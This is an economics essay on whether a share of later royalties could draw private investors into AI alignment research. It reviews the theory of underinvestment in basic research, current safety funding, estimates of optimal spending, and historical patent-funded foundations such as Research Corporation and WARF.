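# Would a share of later royalties attract private investment into AI alignment research?

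## Why private investors pay for little basic research

Basic research is work done to understand how something works, with no particular product in view. Universities and governments have long done most of it. By 2008, American industry was spending over $200 billion a year on research and development, compared with about $85 billion from the federal government (Gans and Murray 2012, *Funding Scientific Knowledge*), but companies put most of their money into work close to something they can sell. Several proposals aim to change this by giving investors a claim on the income from technologies that other people later build on a discovery, through patents, royalties or a compulsory levy on sales. Whether such a claim could bring private money into AI alignment research depends on how much of the value of that research an investor could collect.

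If a company's chemist finds a compound that lowers blood pressure, the company can patent it. Until the patent runs out, anyone else who wants to sell the drug needs the company's permission and usually has to pay for it. But when a group of computer scientists publishes a way to detect, from the activity inside a language model, when its answers are deceptive, any developer (a company that trains large AI models) can use the method immediately without owing anything to the scientists or their funders. An investor looking for a return would therefore pick the drug, even though the method might well do more good.

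Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It includes training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the study of what happens inside a model as it answers. It is part of the wider field of safety research, which also includes testing for dangerous abilities and protecting against misuse. Some alignment research also improves products. RLHF, for example, makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Much of the rest is basic research, funded mainly by developers, charities and governments.

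### What an investor can own

A patent is a right, usually lasting 20 years from filing, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A licence is the patent owner's permission to use the invention. A university might license its patent on an enzyme to a manufacturer of diagnostic kits, which would then pay the university a royalty, often a percentage of sales. At 3%, kits that sell for $200 million a year would bring the university $6 million a year. Equity is part ownership of a company. Someone who buys a tenth of a start-up working on the enzyme gets roughly a tenth of the price if a larger firm buys the start-up, even if the enzyme has never earned a royalty.

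Investors need claims like these because knowledge is close to a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop people from using it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of government support for computing, gives smog-free air and missile defence as other examples. It also cites Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a flame, which lights a second candle without dimming the first.

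When research benefits people who did not pay for it, economists call that benefit a spillover. For example, Du Pont began basic research on molecular structures under the chemist Wallace Carothers in 1927 and reached mass production of nylon in 1939, after five years and $27 million of applied research, according to Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance*. European scientists quickly used Carothers's findings to develop their own synthetic fibres. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) says that firms that benefit in this way "free-ride".

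Appropriability is the degree to which whoever pays for research can capture the value it creates. It is high for a drug molecule and close to nil for a mathematical theorem. It also varies by industry. The National Research Council observes that patents matter a great deal in pharmaceuticals and less in computing. This suggests that alignment research may be harder to finance the way investors finance drugs.

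### Nelson and Arrow

Two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, shaped the modern argument. The first was Richard Nelson, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). The abstract of his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* restates his point that basic research pays off by making later inventions possible, often a wide range of them, and that nobody can predict which ones. A standard example is the bacteria that biologists found in and near hot springs in Yellowstone Park. They produce an enzyme that remains stable at high temperatures, which turned out to be crucial to the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA behind many diagnostic kits and much forensic work. To get its money's worth, a company paying for the original fieldwork would have needed to be in all of those businesses or have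 some claim on them.

Nelson also argued, in a passage Gans and Murray quote, that if industry does any basic research at all, that is a reason to expand it. If companies expand their basic research until the last dollar they spend earns them exactly a dollar, the total return on that dollar is more than a dollar, because other people benefit too. If a non-profit laboratory can do the work as cheaply, then someone should spend more on it.

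In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of information and found three reasons why a market economy would produce too little of it.

One reason is that research is risky. Nobody can fully predict what a project will find, and investors who cannot shed that risk will avoid projects that are worth doing on average. Insurance would help, but an inventor who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed, much as generous fire insurance makes a householder careless. Arrow thought the best private enterprise can do is to run research inside large corporations, with many projects that are each small relative to the company's revenue, so that the company in effect insures itself. He considered this an imperfect solution.

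Another reason is limited appropriability, meaning that discoverers can capture only part of the value of what they find. A buyer of information can reproduce it very cheaply, employees take it to their next job, and using it in a product reveals at least some of it. Buyers also cannot judge information until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. Patents only partly solve these problems. Arrow imagined someone discovering, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Manufacturers who use the metal for that purpose could perhaps be made to pay. But the discovery may also lead another inventor to test chemically related metals, and then that inventor and everyone who benefits from the results have used it too. Charging them all would require a system of partial property rights, varying with how much each had relied on the discovery, and Arrow doubted that any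 patent law could provide one. A scheme that pays early discoverers from the sales of much later products attempts to do this.

The last reason is that information costs almost nothing to share once it exists. Society benefits most when the information is free, but then nobody recovers the cost of producing it. Better patents do not solve this, because the more successfully inventors charge for their information, the more potential users go without it.

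Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, because its output serves only as an input to other research. A finding used in further research is harder to charge for than one that goes straight into a product, and its value is harder to predict. A company could profit from such a finding by keeping it from rivals, but later research as a whole would then have less to build on.

Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 to society on average, after allowing for the chance of failure. Society would gain 80, but a funder who can capture only 10 of the 100 would lose 10, so a sensible investor declines. More generally, a funder who captures a share *s* of a project's value *V* will pay its cost *C* only if *sV* is greater than *C*, whereas society gains whenever *V* is greater than *C*. Projects worth more than *C* but less than *C/s* therefore go unfunded. With a cost of 20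 and a share of one tenth, those are the projects worth between 20 and 200.

Whether investors fund a project therefore depends heavily on their share of its benefits, and published estimates of that share vary widely. The textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation* reports studies in which the original inventor receives between a third and a half of the economic benefits. At a third, the project above would comfortably go ahead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, uses about 2%, at which a project costing 20 would have to be worth 1,000 to attract funding. Both figures are for innovations in general. If Arrow was right, the share should be lower for basic research.

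Royalties do not fully close the gap even where nobody can copy without paying. Arrow analyzed the case of an inventor who licenses a cheaper production process to a competitive industry. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the industry makes a good for 60 a unit and buyers take 100 minus the price, or 40 units. A new process cuts the cost to 50. Producers can go back to the old process, so the inventor can charge at most 10 a unit and earns 400. Free use of the process would have been worth 450 to society. Now suppose the process cuts the cost to 10 instead. The most profitable royalty is 45 a unit, which brings in 2,025, but free use would have been worth 3,250. The inventor's share of the potential benefit falls from 89% to 62%. Arrow tentatively concluded that the market is biased against major inventions in particular.

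Arrow concluded from all this that the best allocation would require government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to finance research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the 1959 paper but admitted wrongly assuming that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. American courts had long accepted a patent on purified adrenaline, reasoning that adrenaline never occurs pure in nature. A later patent covered an antibody that recognises stem cells and any other antibody that does the same, which in effect gave its owner control over a natural substance useful mainly to other researchers. So an investor can sometimes get a legal claim on basic research. Nelson thought such claims do harm, because progress comes from many people trying competing ideas and the patent's owner decides who may try.

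Markets can also spend too much on some kinds of research, and the National Research Council describes cases of this. A company may redesign a product to make a trivial improvement that takes a rival's customers. Several companies may pursue the same blockbuster drug, or race to patent an invention when society would lose little by waiting another week for it. In each case the private reward exceeds the public benefit.

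### Why companies do some of it anyway

Some companies do basic research even though it seems a poor investment. AcaWiki's summary of Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, lists the main reasons. Established firms can wait a long time for a return. People working on applied problems sometimes make basic discoveries by accident. Taking part in a research community is often the best way to keep up with it. Where one large customer dominates a market, as governments sometimes do, a firm can show that customer it is competent by doing good science.

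The British biochemist Terence Kealey went much further, in a 1996 book and again in *The Case against Public Science*, an essay for Cato Unbound (2013). Kealey disputes the premise that copying is cheap. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 48 products that companies copied in the 1970s and found that copying cost on average 65% as much as the original invention and took 70% as long. Much scientific knowledge is also tacit, meaning that it cannot be fully written down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of a type of laser in 1971, only scientists who had visited a laboratory with a working example had managed to build one. A firm therefore has to employ researchers to understand other people's research, and researchers good enough to follow a field will also add to it. Kealey counts this as a "down payment" of 35%, which brings the full cost of copying to 100% of the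 original cost. He thinks this explains why companies worldwide spend about 7% of their research budgets on pure science.

The argument about tacit knowledge is good, but Kealey doesn't measure the 35%, which comes from subtracting 65 from 100. Mansfield's products also came from chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and a published method that comes with working code would probably cost less to copy. More important for an investor, none of the money copiers spend goes to the person they copy, as Kealey acknowledges. A company with its own laboratory benefits from doing basic research even when the results leak, because its staff learn to use everyone else's results. An outside investor who holds only a claim on future income doesn't get that benefit. Kealey and Rosenberg may therefore explain why an AI developer would pay for alignment research in-house, but not why a pension fund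 would invest in it.

In *A Science Funding Contrarian* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), a review of Kealey's book, Nelson accepted that government attempts to develop particular commercial technologies had mostly gone badly, but disagreed with Kealey about basic research. Companies sometimes fund it, Nelson argued, but this does not show that the knowledge is private, because other firms also benefit. Large electronics companies had paid for basic research while they dominated their markets and few competitors could exploit the results, but they cut it back when they faced global competition. Nelson concluded that business support is "limited and fragile". More recent evidence supports this: *Killing the Golden Goose?*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, found that large firms appear to value the patents that science yields but not the scientific capability behind them.

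Nelson also argued that when a company keeps basic knowledge to itself, society loses, because wider use would have cost nothing. This argument would hold even if Kealey were right about copying. In *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out*, also for Cato Unbound, Kealey conceded that research cannot be left to the for-profit sector alone, and looked to foundations and charities for the rest. He and Nelson disagree about whether governments should step in, but neither expects profit-seeking investors to pay for all the basic research that society needs.

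### What funders ask for in return

Gans and Murray distinguish this shortage of money, the "funding gap", from an "openness gap", in which private investors may pay for a project but keep the results to themselves. When Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome, some observers called the public Human Genome Project a waste and wanted it ended. The public project's funders replied that they were committed to releasing their data quickly and in full, while Celera kept its data under tight control.

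In Gans and Murray's model, each funder decides what sort of project to support and whether researchers may keep the results secret, publish them, patent them, or both patent and publish them. Scientists have their own preferences and can turn down an offer, so these terms affect which projects go ahead under which funder, as well as who can read the results. Gans and Murray show that a public agency's choices may produce openness in the short term but less innovation later.

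Investors who expect royalties would favour projects likely to produce something patentable, and would want the patent application filed before anyone publishes. Researchers who care most about getting a safety method into general use might well refuse the money, and funding would gradually shift towards alignment research that somebody can sell.

Research can be valuable even if the people who paid for it can't collect any of that value. Whether they can depends on who they are. A government recovers part of the spillovers through taxes on the whole economy, as the Effective Altruism Forum post points out. A developer may recover some through better products and better-informed staff. An outside investor has only a contract or a property right, and needs someone who is obliged to pay under it.

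## Who pays for alignment research and how large the shortfall is

Philanthropists, governments and developers pay for nearly all alignment research, and none of them needs the research to earn royalties. Their spending has grown quickly, but the total is hard to calculate because the published figures overlap. Most of these figures also cover safety research as a whole, so they overstate spending on alignment.

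### Philanthropy and governments

The best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion in total to work on existential risk from AI.

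Commitments can cover several years, so $1 billion committed in 2026 may not all be spent that year. The totals also include money for security and "fieldbuilding", or bringing more people into the field. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years. But Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is for alignment research. It gives $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

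These figures leave out other donors. Some are small, such as a fund described in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000. Others own large stakes in AI companies. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to their giving if those stakes lost most of their value.

Governments give less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant programme for alignment research. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million (roughly $36 million) to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and money from other backers, including Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities, so an estimate of the field's total funding could easily count these contributions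 twice. However, it excludes the cost of the Institute's own technical staff, who number over 100. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the Institute now thinks it unlikely that it will run a similar programme in 2026.

### Developers and private investors

Developers' own spending is the biggest gap in the figures, and the nearest substitute is a headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or about 15% of the technical researchers.

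The author made "an intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, counting only teams that work on safety full-time. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept revising the numbers for past years upwards, which suggested that the latest count was also too low, by 50 to 100%. But not everyone counted does alignment research. About 100 of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which mainly test models.

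Headcount alone does not show how much developers spend. If each researcher at a developer cost $2 million a year in pay and computing power, a made-up figure, 90 researchers would cost $180 million a year and 180 would cost $360 million, about what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Developers also give outside researchers some help. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people studying the safety of openly available models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

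Private investors have put money into companies that sell testing and security, but there is little sign that they fund basic alignment research. *AI Safety*, from the market blog New Market Pitch, gives LMArena as its best example of investment in AI evaluation. LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026, but its business is ranking models, not alignment research. A few venture funds do back the Alignment Project, which offers its grantees investment if their work has commercial uses.

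These sums are small next to what investors spend on AI development. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round shortly before filing to go public, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. That is about 65 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to write, that developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of Anthropic's $65 billion will pay for its safety teams, so the two sides of the comparison overlap a little. The comparison also doesn't show how much safety research would be enough, because training a large model costs far more than studying one.

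### How much would be enough

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 comes to between 5 and 10% of income.

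That would be the right amount if the money removed the whole risk. Jones's model adjusts for how well the spending works. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If *x* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the risk that remains is

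0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*x*

Jones then weighs the lives saved against the consumption people give up. In the model, the optimal choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones assigns no value to future generations in this calculation.

Since the right inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, such as a risk between 0 and 2% and a life worth between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, zero in 33%, and between zero and 1% in fewer than 2%. Summaries such as *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) report these results as a range of 1 to 8%, which leaves out the runs where the best amount was zero.

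Its recommendation depends largely on how well the spending works, which Jones assumes instead of estimating from data. If spending a year's GDP removed only 10% of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would be zero.

The main result also fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, while lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count only one year of lost consumption for ten years of spending. If all ten years are counted, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety on Jones's main assumptions, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% figure is probably much too high as well.

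There is still a good case for a much smaller increase in spending. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's formula implies a smaller effect, but Jones also assumes that research starts with no cheap and promising projects. A few hundred researchers working on a young problem could plausibly do better. The case for spending several billion dollars a year is therefore stronger than the case for spending 1% of American GDP, which is about $290 billion.

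### Three causes of the shortfall

The public gets the value of the lives that alignment research saves, and nobody pays the researchers for it. Developers don't fund enough safety research on the public's behalf, for three separate reasons.

One reason for the shortfall is free-riding, as with other basic research. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect countries as well as companies to free-ride. A royalty addresses this by making those who use a method share its cost. If five AI companies use it and each pays a fifth of the cost, whoever created it gets the money back.

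Another cause is that much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million to run and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which $3 million would fall on the developer. The developer will not run the test even without a royalty, and adding one would raise the cost further, so the owner of the method would earn nothing. A law that made the developer run the test or pay for the harm would help. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of AI are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

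The third cause is competition. Suppose two developers can each release a model now or spend three months making it safer. If both wait, each earns 10. If neither waits, each earns 6, because accidents drive customers away. If only one waits, it earns 2 and its rival earns 13. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by releasing now, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 10. A royalty on the safety method makes this slightly worse, because it takes money only from a developer that waits. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same problem between countries, which may hold back on safety for fear that rivals will spend their money on weapons or economic advantage instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. We would expect this from companies that would each like to wait but not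 alone, though a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown.

Royalties therefore help only with free use, and how much an investor can earn depends on how large that problem is compared with the other two. A legal claim on a method could be valuable if developers already want the method but don't pay for it. A claim on a method they don't want is worth nothing until something else creates demand.

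### Which safety work is a public good

Free use is a bigger problem for some kinds of work than for others. Blomquist and colleagues treat a world with safe AI as a full public good, like a stable climate. Knowledge from safety research is nearly one, because intellectual property can restrict access to it only for a while.

Computing power, research money and skilled staff, by contrast, are ordinary private goods in the sense that one team's use of them leaves less for others. A chip that is running one team's experiment cannot run another's, and a researcher who joins Anthropic is no longer available to a university. Good procedures for handling accidents are easy to share, but the experts who can put them into practice are scarce.

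Economists also use the term "club goods" for things that many people can use at once but whose owner can keep others out. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. A patented safety method would be a club good, at least until the patent expired. To earn a royalty, an investor has to limit knowledge that would otherwise be free to those who pay for it, as a subscription journal does.

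A royalty could be dangerous where safety depends on the least careful developer. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI with infectious disease, where one country's poor surveillance endangers its neighbours. If a royalty leads one struggling developer to skip a safety method, people everywhere face more risk, including the customers of the developers that paid. The problem is smaller for a method that matters mostly to the few companies with the most advanced models, since they could easily afford the royalty.

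Safety work also differs in how much it improves the product. Blomquist and colleagues think that tools for spotting harmful content, procedures for responding to accidents and ways of shutting a model down can be separated fairly clearly from work that makes models more capable. Technical alignment research and work on reliability are harder to separate. This overlap gives developers a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, but also a reason to keep the results to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues add that calling safety a public good could discourage companies from funding it, if people then expect them to share what they discover while still bearing the cost.

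### Whether money is the constraint

The shortage of safety research may not be due to a lack of money, because philanthropic funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. Some of the new money can pay for the computing power that experiments need, but some will probably just raise salaries.

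Coefficient Giving has argued that the main problem is a shortage of grantmakers rather than money. Its May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and too few people who can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. The organisation also thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

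The post was a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to make the job sound important. One reader, who sometimes makes grants for another funder, was not convinced and named five groups that could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The post's author replied that a good group might still lack money because it wanted other donors, because its extra projects were not quite good enough, or because nobody had had time to look at its latest request. In the last case the group is short of money, as the reader argued, but another donation to Coefficient Giving would not help it.

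The UK's grant programme offers some evidence that money is a constraint. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. It may therefore have turned down dozens of strong proposals for lack of money. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million, at an average of £450,000 each.

There may also be a shortage of ambitious ideas, or of people willing to risk their careers on them. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and grants reward safe choices, and wishes that the typical safety researcher would take on harder problems. In reply, a commenter called Buck argues that one ambitious programme, the attempt to work out in detail how neural networks compute their answers, was probably bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Even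 if funders paid researchers to take more risks, they would still have to judge which risks were worth taking.

The comparison with data centres therefore overstates the case that the field is short of money. That case is strongest for expensive experiments, for groups that want to depend less on one donor, and for good projects that nobody has had time to assess. Private investors could help with the unassessed projects, since they would bring their own people to look for them. But they would look for profitable projects, and they would be competing with grants. A researcher who can get $500,000 from a charity and keep all the rights has little reason to take the same amount from an investor who wants a share of the royalties.

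## How patent income has paid for science

Patent income has paid for university research for more than a century. One of the first inventions to provide it was a safety device, the electrostatic precipitator, which removes particles from smoke. In 1912 the American chemist Frederick Cottrell and three partners gave up their patents on it so that the earnings could fund other people's research.

### Cottrell's precipitator

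A precipitator gives particles in a gas stream an electric charge, so that they stick to a collector instead of leaving through the chimney. The idea dates to 1824, and the physicist Oliver Lodge tried to build a working version in 1885. Cottrell succeeded in 1906 with a better high-voltage supply and electrodes that released current from many small points, according to *Using Science to Support Research*, a 70th-anniversary history by Research Corporation, the foundation that received the patents. A consulting chemist, a professor and a lawyer invested in the work and became Cottrell's partners. By 1909 precipitators were running at Du Pont's powder works on San Francisco Bay and at the nearby Selby lead smelter.

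These companies had two reasons to buy. First, their fumes harmed the neighbours, who could go to court. California sued the Selby smelter over its fumes, and the case reached the state's supreme court in 1912 (*People v. Selby Smelting and Lead Co.*). Second, the dust was worth money. The Mining Foundation of the Southwest notes that the process recovered valuable metals from smelter dust, and at other plants it sometimes collected useful chemicals. A popular magazine of the time called it "a means for turning smoke into money". *Frederick Gardner Cottrell* (Bush, 1952) also lists operators of cement kilns among the customers.

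Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a precipitator costs a smelter $100,000 and catches metal worth $60,000. The smelter will not buy it just to protect nearby farms. If the precipitator also saves the smelter $50,000 in legal damages, it is worth buying, even with a royalty of a few thousand dollars. The demand came from the recovered metal and the threat of lawsuits, and the patent determined who collected the royalty. A safety method for AI would also need buyers with a financial reason to use it.

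Cottrell considered giving the patents to the University of California, but worried that success would make universities compete for money and scientists become secretive. The Smithsonian Institution declined to take them and suggested a separate organisation. This became the Research Corporation, a non-profit foundation that ran as a business and spent its surplus on science.

The foundation's directors supplied its starting capital by buying stock, which Cottrell insisted on limiting to $10,100. They had not expected a profit and did not make one, because the foundation never paid a dividend and bought the stock back three years later at the same price.

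Research Corporation had planned only to license the precipitator, but engineers new to the device could not build or run it reliably, so the foundation had to design and make precipitators itself. This is the problem of tacit knowledge that Kealey described, and it made the income depend on an engineering business as well as on patents.

One of the foundation's first grants, $5,000 in 1923, went to Robert Goddard, who was developing the first liquid-fuel rocket to fly. In the 1930s the foundation supported the first large Van de Graaff generator, which produced very high voltages for physics experiments, and Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. From 1951 it supported the radio astronomer Grote Reber. Other inventors donated patents to the foundation, including those on a way of producing hybrid seed corn, the synthesis of vitamin B1, the first antifungal antibiotic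 and the concept behind the maser and the laser.

Most of the ideas people first sent to the foundation were bad. For example, the secretary of the Smithsonian recommended a beef extract called Meatox, which tasted bitter, smelled foul and upset people's stomachs. By its 70th anniversary, the foundation had assessed some 15,000 inventions and funded thousands of scientists, 17 of whom later won Nobel Prizes. Some of them would no doubt have done well without it, although there was little other money for science in its early decades.

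### Vitamin D and the Wisconsin foundation

In the early 1920s Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, discovered that ultraviolet light increases the vitamin D in food. He wanted the university to benefit, and in 1925 he founded the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) with two deans and a board of successful alumni, according to WARF. The foundation patents discoveries made at the university, licenses them to companies and uses the proceeds to support research there.

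Cottrell never intended the Research Corporation to depend on interest and dividends, but WARF's trustees, several of them bankers, wanted investment income and began putting the royalties into stocks and bonds in 1930. The Steenbock patents earned $14 million, according to WARF's *A Professional Investment*, and over three decades one trustee's choice of stocks helped turn this into $53 million. By the mid-1950s the foundation had given $13 million of that to the university and kept $40 million. The endowment held $2.6 billion in 2015, or 185 times the Steenbock royalties, and $3.0 billion by June 2023 (WARF's *Meeting the University’s Current and Future Needs*).

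Royalties from inventions after vitamin D also went into the endowment. But the foundation's own historian writes that most of its growth in its first 50 years came from investments, not from science.

The foundation provided $160.7 million of support in the year to June 2026 (WARF, 2026). Of this, $39.6 million was services the university did not have to pay for, such as patenting and managing investments, and $121.1 million was grants, including a $27 million supplement for special projects. The announcement does not divide the total into royalties and investment income. But spending 4% of a $3.0 billion portfolio each year would provide $120 million, so investments could probably cover nearly all the grants even if the royalties stopped.

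The foundation changed how it divides licence income, starting in July 2026. Of every $1 million a licence brings in, the inventors receive $200,000, and their laboratory, department and dean's office receive $50,000 each (WARF). Those three must spend their shares on research and related scholarly work. The foundation keeps the remaining $650,000. The inventors' 20% and the university's 15% have not changed, but the laboratory, department and dean's office now split the university's share.

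After a century, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) still finds early research hard to license. *After a century investing in innovation, WARF looks to the future*, an article in In Business Madison, reports its chief executive as saying that companies do not want very early technology, so in the past it went undeveloped. The foundation's historian adds that existing companies often avoid the risk of patents on basic research. The foundation now develops such inventions itself and invests in start-ups that use them.

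### Bayh-Dole and university licensing

Few American universities had anything like WARF until Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act in 1980. Before then, the federal government generally owned the inventions from research it paid for, and companies rarely used them. Federal agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them (Palmer, 2026, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*). The act lets universities, non-profits and small businesses own these inventions instead. By 2025, universities owned about 60% of the patents on inventions supported by federal money, and the government owned about 9%.

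*Technology Transfer* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how universities can come to own inventions from government-funded research. A researcher reports an invention to the university, which has two months to tell the agency that funded the work. The university then has up to two years to decide whether to own the invention. If it chooses to, it normally has to apply for a patent within a year and try to get the invention into use. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes. Researchers usually assign their rights to the university and receive a share of any income in return.

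Universities and other recipients of federal money chose to own 56% of the inventions they reported between 2020 and 2024. They were still considering 18% and turned down 21%, most often because they did not expect to find a company to bring the invention to market. The remaining 5% were biological materials or research tools that they did not patent. These figures cover only findings already recognised as inventions, which most basic research never produces.

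A patent is also no guarantee of income. Agarwal, in *From Lab to Marketplace*, reports that in 2025 American university research led to 13,729 patent applications and 761 new products, or one product for every 18 applications. The products mostly come from older research, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Income is also very uneven across universities:

| University | Licence income in 2025 survey or report | Agreements earning income |
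|---|---|---|
| Utah | $55.3 million | not given |
| Iowa | $1.63 million | 67 |
| South Alabama | $16,108 | 6 |

Utah ranked ninth in the country (University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization*). Iowa earned an average of about $24,000 per agreement, judging by the University of Iowa's *Technology Transfer* (2026), and the University of South Alabama earned about $2,700. The Association of American Universities, which represents large research universities, acknowledges in *Protect Bayh-Dole* (2025) that most university patents earn little.

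Most university licensing offices cost more than they bring in. Walter Valdivia of the Brookings Institution estimated in *University Start-Ups* (2013) that 130 of 155 American universities did not earn enough from licences in 2012 to cover their licensing staff and patent lawyers. Eight universities took half of all the income. These figures are old, but the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impacts of Proposed Patent Royalty Tax* (2025) still describes most offices as running at a loss. The coalition campaigns to protect the Bayh-Dole Act and has an incentive to report losses because they help its case against taxing royalties, but Valdivia did not have that incentive.

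Universities earn little from licensing patents compared with what they spend on research. American universities earned $1.95 billion in gross royalties in 2015, down from a peak of $2.4 billion in 2008 (National Science Board, *Academic patenting and licensing activities*, 2018). NYU's *Beyond the License* reports more than $109 billion in research spending by the universities and research institutions in the 2024 survey by AUTM, the association of university licensing managers. Even if licence income had doubled since 2015, it would pay for less than 4% of that.

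Royalties are also becoming less important relative to equity. In the 2024 survey, gross licence income fell 24% and royalties based on sales fell more than 40%, while income from selling shares in start-ups rose 25%. A speaker at an AUTM webinar attributed much of the fall to unusually good results in the previous couple of years, so it may not last. But shares suit a university whose invention is years away from sale, because they can pay out before any royalty does.

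The act's supporters quote much larger numbers. In its latest report, which Palmer describes, the coalition credits federally funded university and non-profit research with $3.3 trillion of economic output between 1996 and 2025. That figure counts economic activity, most of which never reaches the university, and is based on data self-reported by institutions. It also doesn't show how much of that activity would have happened without patents. In *Designing Public–Private Transactions that Foster Innovation*, Maurer points to many cases in which companies were using an invention before the university noticed and asked for royalties. In those cases the patent made money for the university but didn't help get the invention used. The same could happen with an alignment method that developers had already adopted from a published paper.

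### The government asks for a share

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take half the profits from university patents that result from federally funded research. He argued that this was fair because taxpayers had paid for the work, and that it would help fund social security and end annual deficits of $2 trillion (Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). Based on the 2015 figures, half of all university royalties would be about $1 billion, or 0.05% of such a deficit.

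The Commerce Department had already threatened in August to take over some of Harvard's patents, alleging that the university had broken Bayh-Dole's rules. Soon after Lutnick's interview, one of the department's agencies announced a funding programme whose recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue with the department.

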